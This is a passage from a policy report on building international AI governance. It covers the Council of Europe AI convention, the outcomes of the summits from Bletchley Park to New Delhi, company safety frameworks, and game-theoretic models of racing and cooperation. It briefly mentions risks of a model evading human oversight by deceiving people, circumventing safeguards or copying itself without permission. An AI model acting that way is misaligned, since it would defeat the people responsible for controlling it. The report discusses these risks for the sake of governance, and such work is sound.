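# Building political momentum for effective international AI governance: obstacles and preconditions

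## What international AI governance is and how governments commit themselves

International AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and understandings through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence together. It ranges from export controls on chips to the labelling of synthetic images. Its most contested part concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions or carry out a long series of actions on a computer without separate training for each task. Because the frontier moves, a rule that names today's models will soon fail to cover the most capable ones. A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of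 control lag behind, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Very few countries build such systems, but the systems will affect nearly all countries. The same panel put the United States at about 75% and China at about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Other countries can benefit because a clinic or a ministry can rent a foreign model over the internet. The harms also cross borders. A criminal can use a model built in one country to attack a hospital in another, and once somebody has copied a model's files, border controls can't stop the files from spreading. A government that makes its own developers slow down for safety tests bears the disadvantage alone, while every country shares the protection. This is the basic reason for governments to act jointly.

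### The forms a commitment can take

The least formal kind of commitment is the communiqué, the text that participants issue at the close of a meeting. A political declaration is more deliberate, and leaders endorse it by name, but it creates no legal obligation. A government that ignores it risks only its reputation. The AI summit series (Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025, New Delhi in 2026) has relied almost entirely on such declarations.

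Companies can also make promises to the public or to a government. Under a US executive order of June 2026, for instance, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence, so a developer can decline without breaking the law. Technical standards, written mostly by engineers in standards bodies, specify in detail how to do things such as test or document a model. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as "soft law", as distinct from the "hard law" of statutes and regulations. Soft law can become hard law when a legislature writes a voluntary standard into a statute, because firms in that country then have to follow it.

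A treaty, or binding agreement, creates obligations under international law for the states that join it, whether it is called a convention, a protocol or a pact. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out broad principles and leaves the details to national law or later agreements.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Governments first give negotiators a mandate, which sets the subject and the participants. Once the negotiators agree on a text, states sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, a signature signals intent and obliges a state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the state does not yet have to carry out the treaty's provisions. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and in most democracies it needs a vote in parliament first. The treaty then enters into force, usually when a set number of states have ratified it. Until then, it does not bind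 any state, even those that have ratified it.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has taken AI furthest along this path. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes the process, which began in May 2019 when the Council's Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. An expert committee delivered the study in December 2020, and a second committee then negotiated the text over ten plenary sessions, finishing in March 2024. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Union signed that day but did not ratify until 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on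 Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty was still not in force at that point, seven years after the Committee of Ministers called for the study.

### Three tests of a commitment

Legal form is only one of the things worth knowing about a commitment, and three tests give a fuller picture:

- **Does it bind?** It does if it creates an obligation under international law that is in force for the states concerned.
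- **Does it change behaviour?** The comparison is with what members would have done anyway. Specialists call this the depth of an agreement. A treaty that every member already satisfied on the day of signing has none.
- **Does it last?** A commitment lasts if it outlives the government that made it, and if it still fits the technology some years on.

Whether a commitment is legally binding and whether it changes what states do can have completely different answers, as the history of arms and war shows. From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from nuclear test explosions on the basis of little more than parallel public statements. This moratorium was not legally binding, but it held until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 is a treaty, still formally in force, in which states renounced war as an instrument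 of national policy. Japan and Italy were both parties, yet Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

### Where governments meet

Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders, the members of the United Nations and the guests of a Chinese state conference met separately to discuss AI. These forums differ widely in who belongs to them and in what obligations their texts can create.

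| Venue | Membership | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Governments and companies that the host invites | None: political declarations and voluntary pledges |
| United Nations (Global Dialogue on AI Governance) | All 193 member states | None: a forum for discussion |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU also attends | None: leaders' declarations |
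| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI convention has 21 signatories, some from outside Europe | Treaty, not yet in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China-led) | 29 states signed the founding agreement in July 2026 | An agreement to set up an organisation |
| Pax Silica (US-led, on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals) | 24 signatories | None: a nonbinding declaration |
| US–China talks | The two governments | None: political understandings |

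### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention, which links AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the only treaty in that list with general rules on the technology. It requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democratic processes, and to have measures in place on matters such as transparency, oversight and accountability for harm (Council of Europe, 2024).

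These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The obligation is looser for other companies. A state must "address risks and impacts" from them, but it may choose whether to apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the treaty's explanatory report. Stoyanova shows that early drafts regulated private actors directly and gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review, and that negotiators removed both in the July 2023 draft. Stoyanova also reports that critics have blamed the United States, which took part as a non-member of the Council of Europe, for weakening the safeguards. However, individual states' influence is hard to document because the Council keeps negotiating positions confidential.

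Three exemptions narrow the scope further. The convention does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, although these must still respect international law, including human rights law. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption matters a great deal for frontier AI, because developers train their models and test them for dangerous abilities before release. The wording does not make clear whether it also covers a powerful model that a company runs only in-house.

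Enforcement is light, with no court and no penalties. Each party sets up an independent oversight body at home and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. Parties seek to settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice, which is easier than amending the text, because an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

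On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* and one ratification, by the EU. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China and India have not signed. A Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed in their own names, so this is true only if the EU's signature counts for them.

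The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Only the EU, which is not a member state, has ratified so far, so four more are needed, at least three of them from member states. If all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Lawyers disagree about how much the convention will then achieve. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises its broad security exemption and its unclear duties on the private sector, which develops and deploys much of the technology. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them. Stoyanova is more hopeful, arguing that abstract wording need not mean weak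 obligations and that the principles can guide the development of human rights standards. The convention could plausibly gain influence this way, but slowly, and over individual rights rather than the safety of frontier models.

The early evidence on the second test is poor. When the EU signed the convention, it decided to implement it exclusively through existing EU law, chiefly the AI Act of 2024, so ratification required it to do nothing new. Ratifying also did not stop the EU from postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months in the summer of 2026. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, and Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures", but neither country has ratified the convention.

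### Why some doubt that binding global rules are wise

The present US government is the most prominent sceptic. It wants AI policy to put adoption and growth first, with voluntary security arrangements for companies, and its delegate argued for this at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. On this view, a licensing regime would slow the firms best placed to find and fix problems, and would be based on guesses about risk. Many poorer countries have a different worry. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. To a state with little computing power and few specialists, strict global rules may look like a way for the leaders to stop others from catching up.

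The classic scholarly defence of soft law is Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They argue that states often choose nonbinding or loosely worded agreements for good reasons. Such agreements are quicker to conclude, require states to give up less sovereignty, and allow for learning when nobody yet understands the problem well. In 2020, the Council of Europe's own experts saw similar advantages in a framework convention over a detailed one, reasoning that precise obligations for AI could be premature, states would be readier to join a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. There is also a security argument that if members cannot check on one another, a binding rule restrains only the governments that take law seriously, which could be worse than having no rule.

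These objections have different targets. The complaint about cheating is about the lack of verification, the means by which members check that others are keeping their commitments, and it would lose much of its force if reliable checks existed. The worry about premature detail is a reason not to fix technical rules in a treaty's text, but it is hardly a reason to reject a binding duty to test models or report serious incidents, with the specifics left to a body that can revise them. Waiting is also risky because, as the UN panel explained in its 2026 report, by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The objection from poorer states is harder to answer by drafting alone because it concerns who gains from the technology, and a treaty that offered them only restrictions would give them little reason to join.

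## What the AI summits promised and what was kept

The promises made at the four AI summits are not legally binding, so their value depends on whether they changed anyone's behaviour and whether the change lasted. The summits differed in title, in size, and in which of the two leading AI powers endorsed the result.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
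| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations at the close | Yes | Yes |

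### Bletchley Park: agreement on the problem

The British government called the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (UK Government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). According to the policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the organisers of the series wanted to strengthen the science of frontier risks, give companies a place to present and improve their safety plans, and build cooperation across geopolitical divides.

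The Bletchley summit succeeded in getting China, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia to endorse the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or accident, and names cybersecurity, biotechnology and the difficulty of keeping systems under human control as particular concerns. Its commitments are much weaker than its account of the risks. Governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding, to develop "respective risk-based policies" that could differ from country to country, and to meet again in 2024.

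Britain, the host, produced the more tangible results. It launched an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as ministers told the UK Parliament. Ministers had also encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the meeting.

At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, less than six months later, three of them had still not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

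### Seoul: pledges with a deadline

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed a Seoul Declaration and a statement on cooperation in safety science, and ministers from a wider group of countries issued a longer statement the next day. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement (MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024). The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign the companies' pledge. That pledge is the best test of what the summits can achieve, because it had named signatories, a defined deliverable and a deadline.

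Sixteen companies signed these Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. Each undertook to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it will handle severe risks from its models, by the time of the French summit. The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from a database of AI policy documents. The procedure it sets out runs roughly like this:

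1. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives examples.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, including protection against theft of the model.
4. It states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is good enough, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

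This last step is a serious promise, at least on paper, but the text leaves much to the companies. They choose the thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. Home governments contribute "as appropriate", and a company need only explain how outsiders take part "if at all". Companies may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a UK government press release, presented the signatories as the world's most significant AI companies. Experts quoted in it were more careful. Bengio welcomed the pledge but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for domestic regulation.

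### What the companies did

The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20 by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list showed 12 companies with a published framework and six without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework.

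Some of those ten would have had a framework anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. The other seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) published their first frameworks between the two summits, several in the final week before the deadline. This is decent evidence that a deadline and a public list of names can get companies to act, even without a penalty.

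A signatory could publish a document and still fall short of its commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, graded the 16 original signatories on the content of what they had published. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) counted Meta and xAI among those that had not met every part of the pledge, although Meta had published a document and xAI had published a draft.

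The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a more recent assessment, covers nine leading developers, seven of which signed at Seoul. Seven outside experts graded the developers from A+ to F, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, so its choice of questions isn't neutral, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

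| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework published by June 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes (still implementing it) | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | D− |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
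| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline, and they faced no consequences. Their grades match those of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. Signing seems to have made no difference for these companies, and the panel attributed even the D− grades largely to Chinese regulation.

The Future of Life Institute reports that existing frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's own safety advisory group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

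Companies have done worst at keeping the promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their *approach* to managing risk, and a policy for a fast-moving technology should change. But the promise not to build a model whose risks nobody can control was unconditional, and it is hard to see how making a pause depend on competitors is consistent with it.

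In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. These are the developers' strictest promises, but they depend on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that they can verify. No summit has tried to negotiate an agreement of this kind. No company has offered to go first, and none has defined what would trigger a pause or end one.

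### The risk thresholds that governments never set

Governments made a parallel promise at Seoul. If each company sets its own risk threshold, the thresholds may differ, and a cautious company may lose ground to a careless one. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU therefore took up the idea of identifying thresholds together. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

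The ministerial statement's wording is weaker than the announcement. In the text reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. But they gave useful examples of severe risks, such as a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

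Advocates then tried to hold the French hosts to the promise. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged the countries going to Paris to begin by agreeing that international, standardised thresholds were needed. The Paris statement did not include even this modest step. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a highly critical account in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concluded that the summit had ignored the Seoul promises entirely. The New Delhi summit did not produce shared thresholds either.

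The two Seoul promises had the same deadline but very different results. Meta knew that any journalist could check whether it had published a framework. Nobody in particular was responsible for drafting the governments' proposals, so there was no one to embarrass when they did not appear. Changes of government and a new host with other priorities surely contributed too.

### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

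The scope of the summits widened in stages, starting at Seoul. Leaders there described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", although the ministers' statement still dealt with severe risks in detail. The French organisers of the Paris summit then renamed the event the AI Action Summit and added separate tracks on topics such as culture and the future of work.

Frontier risk almost disappeared from the programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts that companies and researchers hastily arranged their own events in hotels around Paris to present their safety frameworks and findings on new security threats. Participants discussed the new scientific report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, in a back room. Meanwhile, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for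 Europe.

The closing statement of the Paris summit committed its signatories to making AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and environmentally sustainable, and to avoiding market concentration. The version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) organises the work around "science, solutions" and policy standards, and ties it to the UN's development goals. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, had signed by the end of the summit. A few more joined later.

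The United States and Britain both refused to sign the text, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety, and criticised countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Observers also suspected that the US government disliked the wording on diversity and inclusion.

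The concrete results from Paris were on energy. The International Energy Agency set up an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*, and a group of large companies joined a coalition for sustainable AI. Both are useful, but neither has much to do with what the Seoul summit had scheduled for Paris.

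India moved further in the same direction with its AI Impact Summit. Earlier meetings had stressed frontier risks and guardrails, whereas India focused on economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability, as The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) explains. The declaration, as published in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), opens with a Sanskrit motto on the welfare and happiness of all. Its seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras", contain only voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The investment figures were again large, and the headline of Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the boost at $200 billion.

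ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, China and France all endorsed the New Delhi text. Renewed agreement between Washington and Beijing was welcome, but they most likely signed because the text required nothing of them. Roughly three times as many countries endorsed it as had endorsed Seoul's ministerial statement, but almost none of the specific undertakings on frontier AI remained.

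The case for widening the agenda is reasonable, because most countries will never build a frontier model, and their governments care about who gets access, which languages the systems handle and whether jobs disappear. Summits that discussed only the dangers of a few American and Chinese products would struggle to keep their interest, and New Delhi was the first of these summits to take place in the Global South. But the United Nations, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the G20 already dealt with development, ethics and access. No other forum was dedicated to governing the most capable models, so dropping that subject left a gap that the added topics did not make up for.

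### What outlived the summits

The scientific report that began at Bletchley, now called the International AI Safety Report, is one of two products that have survived every change of host. Bengio's team presented an interim version at Seoul and the first full report shortly before Paris. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, and leaves policy choices to governments. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that work led by scientists can make disputes less political and earn trust across geopolitical divides. This effect has limits, since the article also notes that the United States did not back the report.

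The other summit outcome that has lasted is a network of government institutes that study and test advanced models. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders announced a "shared ambition" to build it so that institutes could share evaluations, data and information about models, and make their testing methods compatible. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.

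As the politics changed, the British and American institutes and their international network dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its stated purpose narrowed from advancing AI safety to the more technical one of working out how to measure what models can do. This was a political retreat, but it kept the American institute inside a group that might otherwise have broken up. Governments will also need agreed measurements if they ever want to write a capability threshold into a rule.

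Both survivors have staff who work between summits, and neither needs a new declaration each year in order to continue.

### Is the series worth keeping?

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include academics from Britain and China and staff of Google DeepMind. They credit the series with keeping companies and officials working towards regular deadlines, and with giving safety teams inside AI companies more influence. They also note that later rules built on the summit pledges, and cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

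The point about later rules is the strongest part of this defence. The Seoul idea of a published safety framework has moved into regulation, which seems to work better than the pledge did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Similarly, OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of accidents, but California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. It is impossible to know how much of this law would exist without Seoul, but the summits probably gave legislators a starting point by helping to settle what a responsible developer should publish.

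The claim that the summits provide a channel to China is partly true. China endorsed three of the four main texts, and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, later joined Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments. Chinese experts also came to Paris to call for cooperation on risk. But China did not endorse the one governmental text that discussed severe risks in detail, and none of the three Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by March 2025.

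Critics see the summits as mostly theatre. Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe used the phrase "summit pageantry" before the Paris summit took place. In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), she argued that symbolic declarations can hide the lack of enforceable rules, and that companies pick the voluntary norms that suit them. She wanted summits to lead to binding treaties. The record supports her on follow-up, since no summit has formally reviewed whether the companies kept their Seoul pledges. Outside groups with small budgets have done that work instead.

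The authors of the Oxford-led memo saw part of this coming. They warned that future hosts might lack expertise in frontier AI and that the focus could drift, and proposed several changes:

- **Two tracks.** A core group of countries with advanced AI, together with the leading developers, would deal with the most capable systems. A second and more open track would cover AI in the public interest, on an agenda that the host sets.
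- **A troika.** The previous, current and next hosts would plan together from a roadmap covering several years, with each host chosen two years ahead.
- **A small permanent team.** A few staff would stay on from one summit to the next, so that each host does not start from nothing.
- **Interim meetings.** Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier commitments.

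After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against steering the series back towards Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risks with economic promotion and social harms would water down all of them. He would instead move security risks into separate channels with technical experts, starting with Britain and the United States and adding other countries later. Chatham House likewise prefers smaller expert or regional meetings, whose results a big summit could later spread.

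The two sides disagree about what a large summit adds. Heads of government attract attention and can commit their ministries, which a workshop of specialists cannot do. But they also bring investment announcements and need a text that everybody can sign. The two-track plan would combine the strengths of both formats if the host protected the core track, but the Paris summit showed how easily a host can decline to do so. A small permanent team and interim reviews would cost little to introduce and would fix the most obvious failure, so they seem worth having whichever side is right about the format.

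Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Chatham House names Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil among the states that could build consensus. Geneva is also home to many UN agencies, which would make it easier to coordinate with the UN's dialogue on AI.

### How to tell a productive summit from an empty one

Some signs of a summit's success are visible on the closing day, and others only after a year or so. The number of signatures and the amount companies promise to invest are both poor guides.

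- The final text names a product, the people responsible for it and a date. The companies' Seoul pledge had all of these, but the governments' plan for thresholds had only the date.
- At least one important signatory will have to do something that it was not already doing. A text that every government can endorse without changing a single policy has no depth.
- The programme includes a public review of the promises made at the previous summit, with the names of those who missed them.
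- The governments that host the leading developers have accepted the parts about frontier AI, and not only a general statement of goodwill.
- Somebody has a budget and a mandate to carry on with the work after the leaders go home.
- A year later, regulators or legislators are using the text, and companies have not quietly rewritten the parts that would cost them most.

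## Why summit diplomacy rarely produces binding rules

Careless hosting partly explains why the summits have rarely produced binding rules, but governments also write weak treaties when they have good hosts and years to prepare. Economists and political scientists have studied the reasons for decades, mostly in trade and environmental policy. Any negotiation on frontier AI would face the obstacles they found, and the summit format adds a few more.

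### Free-riding

A state free-rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself, as a country would if it skipped the safety tests that others required of their developers. No higher authority can force a state into a treaty, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members do better by staying in than by leaving. Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) works out how many members such an agreement can keep.

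Suppose the model has 20 identical states. A state that exercises restraint gives up 3.5 units and provides every state, including itself, with a benefit of 1. No state does this alone, because it would give up 3.5 to gain 1. But treaty members decide together, and restraint benefits them as a group once their number exceeds 3.5 (the units each gives up divided by the benefit), so the treaty needs at least four members.

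- With four members, each nets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The 16 outsiders get 4 each and pay nothing.
- If one member leaves, the other three would net −0.5 each, so they give up restraint and everyone gets 0. The state that left has lost 0.5, so it had no reason to leave.
- If a fifth state joins, its own payoff falls from 4 to 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so it stays out.
- If all 20 restrained themselves, each would net 20 − 3.5 = 16.5.

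The four-member treaty is stable, but it produces a total gain of 66 units out of a possible 330.

Barrett's other main result is that, in general, the more the world stands to gain from cooperation, the fewer states a self-enforcing treaty can hold. If each state in the same example had to give up 19.5 to show restraint, all 20 would join, because the treaty would stop being worthwhile as soon as one left, but each would gain only 0.5.

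This assumes that members keep their promises. Under international custom, states are expected to honour the treaties they join but are not obliged to join any. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett complains that the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, concentrated on targets and timetables and neglected how to make states take part and comply. AI negotiators could easily make the same mistake by perfecting a list of capability thresholds.

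### How well the model fits frontier AI

The 20 states in the example are identical, but the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A promise by Uruguay not to train frontier models would have no practical effect. For rules on development, the number of states that matter is closer to two than to 20, which should make binding rules easier to agree on.

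In Barrett's model, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. Barrett shows that two states that deal with each other indefinitely can always sustain full cooperation by punishing any cheating, whereas even three states may be too many. But this works only if punishment is still possible after the cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI restraint between a leading and a following country, assumes that nobody can reverse or punish a late breakout. If that is right, having only two players is much less reassuring.

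Frontier AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma at all. In the example with 20 states, each state's restraint does some good by itself. But if any one uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, restraint by one country would do little good while another raced ahead. Suppose there are two states, and each loses 3.5 by restraining itself but gains 10 only if both do. Each then nets 6.5 if both restrain themselves and 0 if neither does. If only one does, it loses 3.5 and the other gains nothing, because the danger remains. A state that trusts the other to restrain itself therefore has no reason to race, but without that trust neither will go first. This is an assurance problem, and reliable verification could largely solve it.

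The example leaves out the benefit of winning the race. If one side could gain an advantage worth more than 6.5 by racing while the other held back, it would do better by cheating, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. The dispute is therefore about how large that benefit is compared with the damage from losing control.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on the cost of a catastrophe, the winner's advantage, the gap between the states and the uncertainty about the technology, there are four possible results:

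- Both pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than it fears losing.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but they and their co-authors concede that the conditions for one look limited at present. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a compatible result with a model of two profit-seeking firms, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can only race. At moderate risk they may race or limit development to the pace of safety research, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder if firms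 can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

So self-interest does not always favour racing, but these models show only what follows from given beliefs about the risk, not what the governments in Washington and Beijing believe. Barrett's original version probably fits better outside frontier development, for instance when many countries have to pay for monitoring misuse and all of them benefit.

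### Depth against participation

States comply with treaties surprisingly often, and in the 1990s a group of legal scholars and political scientists concluded that punishment was mostly unnecessary. They attributed breaches to vague wording, weak administration or unexpected economic change, and recommended assistance and transparency. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose which promises to make, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that treaties require little. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

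Their trade model shows why deeper agreements are harder to enforce. Two states start with tariffs of 100%, agree to cut them, and punish cheating by raising them again for a while. A threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern should hold wherever cheating becomes more profitable as the rules get stricter.

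AI commitments fit this pattern well. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, which required nothing new of it. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge have kept their promise to publish a safety framework better than their more demanding promise to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

Climate treaties show how negotiators weaken commitments to attract and keep members. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that the 1992 UN climate convention has almost universal membership and perfect compliance, but does not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required modest cuts from some rich countries. After the United States declined to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded and received more generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. This kept them in the treaty but reduced its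 effect, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were still 30% above its target.

Supporters of the Kyoto Protocol reasonably saw it as a first step that later agreements would tighten, but Barrett argues that stricter limits will achieve nothing unless the treaty also gives states a reason to join and comply. Trade penalties can provide that reason. However, Barrett and Dannenberg warn in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) that when countries outside the agreement may retaliate, the best result is a coordination problem that states may fail to solve.

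### Consensus drafting

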